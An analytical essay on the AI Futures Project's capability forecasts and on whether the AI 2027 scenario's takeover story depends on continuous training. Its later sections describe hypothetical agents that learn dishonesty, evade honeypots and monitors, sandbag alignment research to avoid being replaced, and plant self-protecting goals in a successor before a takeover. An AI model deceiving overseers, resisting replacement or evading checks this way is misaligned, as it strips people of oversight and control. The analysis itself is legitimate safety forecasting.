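Suppose AC would take six years to arrive without AI speeding up progress. If AI speeds up progress by an average of 1.5 times on the way, AC arrives in four years. If the average is 1.2 times, it arrives in five. A forecaster who lowers the estimate from 1.5 to 1.2 therefore adds a year to the forecast without changing their opinion about how hard AC is to build or how fast progress will be afterwards.

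### August 2026: coding uplift and revenue

By August the AI Futures Project wanted an alternative to time horizons, partly because it wasn't clear that any finite horizon corresponds to AC. Its favourite was coding uplift.

Coding uplift grows steeply near full automation. In a simplified picture, AI does its share of the coding in no time and people do the rest at their old speed. The uplift is then

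1 ÷ (share of the coding left to people).

The uplift is 2 if AI does half the work, 10 if it does 90% and 20 if it does 95%, so going from 90% to 95% doubles the engineers' speed. In the project's own, more complicated model, the share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, and the project set the top of the curve above 100%. If the curve levelled off at exactly 100%, people would always be better at some important coding tasks, which the project considers unrealistic.

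A forecast based on uplift depends less on how AC is defined. Kokotajlo put the uplift at AC at 20, while the full model gave 32 in the median case. Going from 20 to 32 takes less than one doubling of the part above 1, or about three and a half months at his rate.

The larger uncertainty is about today's coding uplift. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 times was a compromise between very different sources. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thought these figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4 times in April 2026. Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate was 1.7 times, but it covered all AI research labour, and coding is probably the part that AI helps most.

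If employees exaggerated their gains by a constant factor, the estimated doubling time would not change. Between September 2025 and Mythos Preview, their reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4, so the part above 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, or 12 times. If they always reported twice the true gain, the part above 1 really rose from 0.125 to 1.5, which is also 12 times. Exaggeration would make the estimate wrong only if it grew, which is possible because enthusiasm for these tools grew a lot over the same months. The first survey also covered only the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code, so the two groups may not have been comparable.

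The project's other new method predicts AC from the revenue of the leading AI developer. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was rising by about 15 points a year. The project expected revenue growth to slow soon, so its forecasts started from growth of five to seven times a year.

Revenue is a poor measure of agents that a company keeps in house. OpenBrain doesn't sell Agent-2, so the agent would bring in no revenue however much it sped up research. As the project acknowledges, revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers.

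The August version also fixed a kind of double counting. The older code treated current progress as about as fast as it would be without AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that effective compute grows by 6 units a year with AI's help and would grow by 5 without it, while time horizons double three times a year. A forecaster who uses the unaided figure would conclude that each doubling needs 5 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7 units. At 6 units a year, the forecast gives 3.6 doublings a year instead of the 3 that researchers observe. This error grows as AI speeds up current research more.

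### Three years of progress waiting for three weeks

The August version simulates the training run of the leading AI model, so software improvements no longer take effect immediately. This makes takeoff somewhat slower.

*AI 2027*'s own numbers show how large the delay can be. In the autumn of 2027 OpenBrain's research yields about a year of algorithmic progress every week, and a footnote gives three weeks as the training time for Agent-4. So by the time a model has finished training,

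3 weeks × 1 year of progress per week = 3 years of progress

have accumulated that the model doesn't contain. If OpenBrain then uses this model while it trains the next one for another three weeks, the working model is about six years behind the research by the time OpenBrain replaces it.

The same run would take about 14 weeks on Dean's lower estimate of OpenBrain's chips. The table shows how much progress accumulates during one run at different research speeds.

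| Speed of algorithmic research | Delay of one day | Delay of three weeks | Delay of 14 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pace | 1 day | 3 weeks | 14 weeks |
| Three times human pace, as with Agent-2 | 3 days | 9 weeks | 42 weeks |
| A year of progress every week | About 7 weeks | 3 years | 14 years |

The delay hardly matters when research moves at a human pace, because three weeks of research rarely change much. This is partly why the correction affects what happens after AC more than the date of AC.

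Researchers can still combine three years of improvements in the next training run, and the old agent keeps working in the meantime. The company loses only the extra speed that a better agent would have added during the weeks of waiting. A company that trains one model after another for three weeks each gets about 17 new agents a year, so the loop can repeat only about 17 times a year.

In the earlier example with research at 100 times the human pace, the loop might not complete one cycle. If the AIs reach the limits in 18 days, they will have found every remaining improvement before a three-week training run that started on the first day ends. The final model would still be much better, but none of the discoveries behind it would have come from better agents.

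By simulating the training run, the project can also estimate the effects of a policy that reduces the compute available for AI development. If a government halves the chips available for a run of fixed size, the run takes twice as long, and a better agent arrives later even if researchers keep finding improvements at the same rate.

The model could still be missing other delays. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, pointed out that real research has many more steps than any such model, so he set a minimum of six months between AC and TED-AI in a quarter of his simulations. He also capped the time in many simulations, because automated chip research might speed up progress.

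### What daily updates would change

If OpenBrain could add each day's discoveries to its agent overnight, about seven weeks of progress would not yet have been added at any time, instead of three years. Agent-2's training schedule would then make the feedback loop considerably faster, by an amount that depends on what the researchers discover.

| Discovery | What it takes to use it | Do daily updates help? |
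|---|---|---|
| Software that runs the agent faster | No training | No, the company can use it at once anyway |
| Better exercises or better scoring | More training of the same weights | Yes, from the next night |
| A better reinforcement learning algorithm | More training of the same weights | Yes, but the benefit builds up slowly |
| Better pre-training data | Some further training, or a new base model | Partly |
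| A new architecture | Usually a new model | Very little |

An architecture is the arrangement of a network's layers and connections. If researchers change it substantially, the old weights no longer fit and the company has to train a new network. Updating the old agent every night doesn't shorten that training run. The old agent can help by writing training data or grading attempts, but the run still takes three weeks if the chips need that long.

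*AI 2027* gives Agent-3 neuralese, which changes how a network passes information back to itself, but Dean's figures suggest that Agent-3 is a later stage of Agent-2. Developers might be able to add neuralese to a trained network and then train it further.

Even an improvement that works with the existing weights needs computing time to take effect. One day of training uses about a twentieth of the computing in a three-week run, so if a better RL algorithm needs the full run to produce most of its benefit, the agent will have only a little of that benefit after the first day. Daily updates bring the first gains forward by weeks, but the last gains by much less.

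If half of OpenBrain's progress comes from discoveries that it can add to the existing weights and half requires a new model, then after three weeks the agent has started to benefit from up to a year and a half of progress. Another year and a half can't be used until the next run. The loop is faster than with three-week runs alone, but much slower than if every discovery were applied immediately. Nobody knows what the real split would be in 2027. *AI 2027*'s emphasis on post-training suggests a larger role for daily updates, but they would barely affect the speed of takeoff if progress depended on a series of new architectures.

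The same question applies to Agent-4, which the scenario describes in one place as a copy of Agent-3 and in another as a new architecture. OpenBrain could start improving a copy overnight, but it would have to wait for a new architecture's training run to finish, however often it had updated Agent-3.

Data could also limit progress. Lifland notes that the August model in effect assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms. He guesses that modelling data separately would make the dates a bit later, at least where AI-written data aren't good enough. Daily updates wouldn't help, because an agent that trains every night needs new and useful data every day, and there may be no suitable data for using an algorithm discovered that morning.

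### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

Before August, the forecasters implied in their supplementary materials that their dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but they hadn't thought much about this, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. They chose the new condition, that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, because they thought it was more informative than guessing how likely governments and companies were to slow down, and by how much.

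Leaving slowdowns out of the forecast makes sense for anyone deciding whether to slow down, because they need to know what would happen if they didn't. But the published dates are therefore not predictions of when the milestones will actually arrive. If slowdowns are at all likely, the expected dates should be later.

The condition also makes the forecasts harder to check. If no Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists by the end of 2027 and companies have paused for six months, the November forecast could still have been right. Someone would have to estimate how much time was lost to the pause. Such estimates can be surprising. Lifland, for example, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay lost two to three days. The November wording is looser than the August one, since it excludes only substantial slowdowns, so a few short stops like OpenAI's in 2026 probably wouldn't excuse a wrong forecast.

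### Why the model underestimated the acceleration

The surprise in November was METR's report, which the forecasters took to imply that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues stress that this is much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Given the even split between algorithms and computing power, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.4 times as fast. Achieving that with labour alone would take more than 2.4 times as much of it, because researchers also need chips for experiments. If algorithmic progress grew with the square root of research labour, as this report assumes for simplicity, the company would need 2.4² ≈ 5.8 times as much labour.

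Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations in the model's inputs and structure. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. One of their leading possible explanations concerns coding in the period close to AC, where errors would have large effects because uplift rises steeply near full automation.

Their extrapolations suggest that METR's figure can be right only if each extra point on the capabilities index has recently increased research uplift by a larger factor than before. If so, a forecaster could have predicted the models' abilities quite well and still underestimated how much those abilities sped up research.

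In August, Halstead had already mentioned another possibility, a rumour discussed by Greenblatt that a "pretraining overhang" might produce above-trend progress in 2026. Presumably this means that companies hadn't yet used all the gains available from better or larger pre-training. Such gains would speed up progress without any feedback loop, and they would eventually run out. METR was confident that training compute wasn't the cause, which counts against the simplest version of this idea but not against better use of the same compute.

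Research taste may also have improved sooner than the forecasters expected. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers. Because of the same work, Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how fast AI's research taste improves. If the result holds for open-ended research, it removes one of the main limits on the loop in *AI 2027*, where Agent-2's taste is still mediocre in January 2027.

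Other people doubt that the loop is strong enough for a takeoff at all. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimated that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Put very simply, suppose that each improvement to AI leads to a further improvement one fifth as large. The total is

1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25,

so AI adds a quarter to progress and the effect then dies away. For the loop to sustain itself, each improvement would have to lead to another at least as large. Naam acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be next.

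He wrote that essay before METR's report, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* made a similar case in November with new data. From June to October, the length of real tasks that AI could do inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that software can score, and that real research is messier.

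This is a serious objection to any forecast that relies on benchmarks, including the November one. But it doesn't directly contradict METR's estimate, because Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which hadn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. AI could also speed up research by doing many short tasks quickly while remaining poor at long ones. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi took a position between the two and put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

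### AI 2040 and daily training

The AI Futures Project's second large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, each country can audit nearly all of the other's AI chips, and the two aim for a middle speed of progress.

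The AI Futures Project's plan deliberately weakens the feedback loop. In discussion of the plan, a reader noted that most progress in the scenario comes from more computing power, while the participants hold back better algorithms. AI labour speeds up algorithmic research much more than it speeds up the supply of chips, so holding back algorithms removes much of AI labour's effect. Another reader objected that researchers might still discover a learning algorithm efficient enough to need few chips, and that the plan lets them publish their ideas. A third thought such a discovery unlikely, claiming that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but gave no evidence for the figure.

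The announcement of *AI 2040* doesn't mention online learning, continual learning or daily updates. The August forecast doesn't return to Agent-2's schedule either, although daily updates might shorten the forecast's new training delay. Neither omission means that the authors have abandoned the idea. In Lifland's August 2026 AXRP interview, the host described *AI 2027* as a branching story with separate numerical forecasts in its appendices. The daily updates come from the story, and the later revisions were to the numerical forecasts.

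## Does the takeover story depend on continuous training?

Very little of the takeover story depends on continuous training. In *AI 2027*, AIs take over because OpenBrain rewards them for succeeding at tasks, can't check most of what they say, and lets them build their own successors. All of this could happen with separate versions released about 11 weeks apart. Progress would be slower and safety tests would stay valid for longer, but every step would still be possible. *AI 2027* doesn't include a version of the story without continuous training, so these conclusions are inferences from its text.

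### How Agent-4 gets its own goals

OpenBrain writes a "Spec", a document of goals, rules and principles that its models should follow. It can train a model on the Spec, but it can't tell whether the model has adopted the principles or only learned to look as though it has. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, assumes that about 95% of the company's research effort goes into making the AIs better at their tasks.

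An appendix on alignment over time describes what this does to the agents:

1. Pre-training produces a network that can imitate many kinds of writer and has no settled character.
2. Alignment training gives it one character, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that this works.
3. Long training on difficult tasks gradually distorts that character. The result is Agent-3.
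4. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and gets much more task training, until the original character is unrecognisable.

The distortion can happen in several ways. The model's idea of honesty may loosen until it allows any claim the model isn't sure is false. Or the model may keep the same idea of honesty but come to value helpfulness more, so that lying to finish a task seems acceptable. An agent can also start to treat a means as an end. At first it might gather information and computing power because it has worked out that they will help with its task. Repeating that reasoning every time uses computing power, so training gradually removes it and leaves an agent that wants information and computing power for their own sake.

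Training can favour dishonesty even if nobody at the company wants it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent fails a task. An honest report earns 0.3. A false claim of success earns 1 if the checker misses it and −1 if the checker catches it. If the checker catches a share c of false claims, they earn on average

(1 − c) − c = 1 − 2c.

This is more than 0.3 whenever c is below 35%. Software tests might catch 95% of false claims about whether a program runs, while a checker might catch only 20% of false claims about whether a research idea is promising. The same agent would then learn to be honest about programs and dishonest about ideas. Agent-3 ends up much like this, passing OpenBrain's honesty tests on well-defined machine learning tasks but telling people what they want to hear on philosophical questions. The calculation doesn't depend on how often OpenBrain updates the weights.

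A model can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is exactly right. Kokotajlo describes an experiment in which a tiny network learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the network went past it to the top-right corner. Seeking the cheese and seeking the corner had earned the same reward in training, so the reward didn't favor either goal.

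Agent-4 ends up with a mixture of drives that training rewarded, such as writing working code and gaining knowledge and power. It understands that OpenBrain wants something else and deliberately works against the company.

The AI Futures Project calls this misalignment an assumption and tries to justify it in the goals supplement. Its members disagreed about which goals Agent-3 would have. Kokotajlo and Lifland each gave a 50% chance that it would have prominent goals that were only correlated with reward in training, while Thomas Larsen gave 80%. Lifland gave a 40% chance that it would have goals matching the written Spec, and Larsen gave 5%. The estimates can add up to more than 100% because an AI can have several goals. Lifland told AXRP that the team probably chose a misaligned outcome because that was already its median view, and that he was confused about how likely alignment was to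 go well.

### From Agent-4 to the takeover

Agent-4 doesn't try to escape from OpenBrain. Lifland said on AXRP that an escaped AI would have far fewer chips than the AIs still inside the companies, and that people might notice it and unite against it. An AI that stays can gain influence over the company's decisions and later over the government's.

Agent-4 therefore keeps doing most of its work as instructed. It holds back on the small part of alignment research that might expose it or solve the problem, and on research that would lead OpenBrain to replace it too soon. It plans to design Agent-5 around a single goal, making the world safe for Agent-4.

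In the race ending, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and the plan works. Agent-5 wins the trust of the company and the government, and in 2028 it directs the building of robot factories. The American and Chinese AIs then negotiate a joint successor that secretly serves both of them. In 2030 the successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Lifland put the point of no return at the end of 2027. He also thought it less than 50% likely that misaligned AIs would kill all humans, since keeping people alive would take so few of their resources.

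### Replacing the daily updates

Suppose OpenBrain freezes each version, uses it for 78 days (OpenAI's average interval between versions in 2025 and 2026) and then replaces it. Each new version still starts from the previous one's weights, so only the schedule differs from the scenario.

This schedule would fit the plot well. OpenBrain has Agent-2 in January 2027, Agent-3 in March, Agent-4 in September and Agent-5 in November. The named agents are more than 14 weeks apart on average, so OpenBrain could have had a frozen version for each.

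| Step in the story | With versions 11 weeks apart | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards success at tasks | Unchanged | The company scores attempts in the same way |
| Honesty training works only where someone can check the answer | Unchanged | A checker that can't recognise a false claim still can't |
| Task training distorts the agent's character | Unchanged, but in larger jumps | Each version adds 11 weeks of training at once |
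| Agents speed up research until Agent-4 exists | Slower | Better training methods take longer to reach the agents doing the research |
| OpenBrain's tests fail to settle whether Agent-4 is safe | Mostly unchanged | Testers have longer with the same weights, but the tests have the same faults |
| Agent-4 gives Agent-5 the goal of protecting it | Unchanged | Agent-4 needs a successor to design, and separate versions provide one |
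| The committee keeps Agent-4 in use | Unchanged | The evidence is still weak and the Chinese rival is still close |
| Agent-5 gains trust and the AIs take over | Unchanged, but probably later | This depends on Agent-5's abilities and on how much people rely on it |

The slower research could still change the ending. A delay of a few months would give OpenBrain's safety team more time to find evidence, governments more time to reach an agreement, and the Chinese company more time to catch up. With a rival two months behind, OpenBrain would have a strong reason to release new versions more often than every 11 weeks, so the delay would probably be shorter than today's release dates suggest.

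A bigger change would be to start each version from an old base model, so that it didn't inherit weights distorted by post-training. AI 2027 describes something close to this in its slowdown ending. OpenBrain goes back to Agent-2's pre-training, removes neuralese and trains a new model called Safer-1. Safer-1 doesn't start from Agent-4's weights, but it is also misaligned, because OpenBrain trains it on largely the same tasks.

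The next model, Safer-2, is aligned. Researchers can read what these models are thinking, so they try many training methods and compare each result with the Spec until one works. The scenario is fiction, so it can't prove that fresh weights would be misaligned, but it attributes misalignment more to the training tasks than to inherited weights.

Daily updates help OpenBrain in one scene of the slowdown ending. Investigators isolate frozen copies of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask each one the same questions about its research. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict each other, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. If OpenBrain used separate versions instead of daily updates, the copies from different weeks might all have the same weights. Investigators could still isolate them and give each one the saved memories from a different week. This would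 probably work nearly as well, because the method relies on the copies being unable to communicate.

### What happens during a 14-day evaluation

Suppose a company starts using an agent on the same day it begins a 14-day safety evaluation of it. If the company updates the agent daily, by the time the results arrive it will be using a version 14 updates newer than the one it tested. If it uses each version for 78 days, the results will apply to the version still in use, which it will keep using for another 64 days.

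The comparison assumes that each update could matter. If the 14 updates only taught the agent obscure programming languages, the old result might still be a good guide, but the company would need a way to know that the updates had done nothing else.

Separate versions don't necessarily reduce the chance of a dangerous change. Suppose each day of training has an independent 0.1% chance of causing one. Over the 14 days of the evaluation, the chance is

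1 − 0.999¹⁴ ≈ 1.4%.

A new version with 78 days of training has a 7.5% chance of having changed dangerously before anyone uses it. Daily updates over the same 78 days would carry the same total risk. The advantage of separate versions is that one evaluation can cover all 78 days of training.

A company with a daily-updated agent could get similar protection in two ways. It could start a new evaluation every day, which would mean running 78 evaluations for every one the other company runs, with 14 in progress at once. Or it could hold back each version until its evaluation had finished, much like Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. Both are possible, but continuous training makes careful testing more burdensome, and a company in a close race would be tempted to skip it.

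Test results that stayed valid for longer wouldn't do much to expose Agent-4. OpenBrain uses honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, but they are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's real work, and Agent-4 recognises them and behaves well. Other tools look for signs of deception in the network's internal activity. They raise alarms about Agent-4, but they also raise false alarms, so OpenBrain can't be sure. If a 14-day evaluation wrongly found Agent-4 safe, OpenBrain would have 64 more days in which to trust it.

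### Is drift a separate danger?

Value drift is a change in an agent's goals after someone has judged it fit for use. Continuous training might add this danger to the usual ones, or drift might be ordinary misalignment under another name. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't debate the question directly, but their texts support parts of both views.

The appendix on alignment over time is the best support for treating drift as a separate danger. Alignment training works on Agent-3, and later training undoes it. An evaluation run before the later training could have correctly shown that the agent was safe, but that result would no longer hold afterward. Agent-4's goals also change gradually while copies of Agent-3 and Agent-4 monitor it, so there may be no single day when it clearly becomes dangerous.

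The agent's own work could add to the problem, because in the goals supplement Agent-3 trains partly on records of its earlier versions doing AI research. If one version started exaggerating its results and the checkers missed it, the next version could learn the habit from those records, and with daily updates this could happen within a day.

On the other view, every update is training, and training produces bad goals for the same reasons whether it happens before or after release. A developer that releases separate versions also gives its models alignment training and task training, but it does both before the final tests, so the character of the model being tested may already have changed. The network in the cheese experiment learned the wrong goal during training, and this caused trouble without any further updates.

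Kokotajlo also gives a reason to expect less drift from an agent that has already had a lot of training. He thinks that goals probably change much more in the first 10% of training than in the last 90%. If total change grew exactly with the logarithm of training time, the 14 days after day 100 would bring about a twentieth as much change as the 14 days after day 1. He adds that continuing to train the same weights, instead of starting from scratch, should eventually help the goals settle, even if the company keeps adding new tasks. If so, an agent with years of continuous training might be more predictable than a series of models each trained from scratch.

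Settled goals aren't necessarily good. Kokotajlo expects that an AI at this stage may learn to "play the training game", doing whatever its trainers reward while keeping its own goals. The appendix compares this to a teenager who has learned to nod through a parent's lectures, so more lectures have little effect. Test results might then stay valid for longer, but further training would be less able to correct a fault.

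The idea that goals settle is also hard to reconcile with Agent-4, whose goals keep changing as its training continues. Perhaps Agent-4's new tasks and learning algorithms begin another period of rapid change. Kokotajlo is unsure about the theory too, and says goals might never settle, because long training could erase the effects of whatever came before.

Freezing the weights wouldn't completely prevent drift. Agent-4's copies think at about 50 times human speed and share a long-term memory. Kokotajlo and colleagues write in a footnote that they go through about a decade of history in two months, which is enough time for new ideas to spread among the copies and change. If OpenBrain froze Agent-4 for 78 days, its copies would go through

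78 × 50 ÷ 365 ≈ 11 years

of history with the same weights. Their shared memory might contain very different ideas at the end, which an evaluation of the weights at the beginning couldn't have covered. Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable likewise becomes dangerous between two rounds of training. A company that wanted its test results to stay valid would have to control the memory as well as the weights.

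The second view therefore better explains where Agent-4's bad goals come from. The first is right that continuous training creates an extra problem for testers, because the agent they are testing may be replaced before they finish. But this problem comes from using new weights before testing them, which a developer that trains separate versions could also do.

Small, frequent changes might even make an agent's goals easier to preserve. Lifland told AXRP about an argument that people who improved their own minds gradually could check at each step that they still had the same values. An AI that changes gradually might be able to do the same. He wasn't sure this applied to *AI 2027*, and gave more weight to the effort Agent-4 puts into aligning Agent-5, which he guessed was at least 1,000 times what humans could have managed.

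If the argument is right, human testers could use it too, by comparing each day's weights with an earlier version they trusted and going back to that version if something had changed. They would have to keep using the same earlier version for the comparison. If an agent's score on an honesty test fell by 0.1 points a day, it would lose almost eight points in 78 days. But if the test was accurate only to within one point, comparing each version with the previous day's would never reveal the fall.
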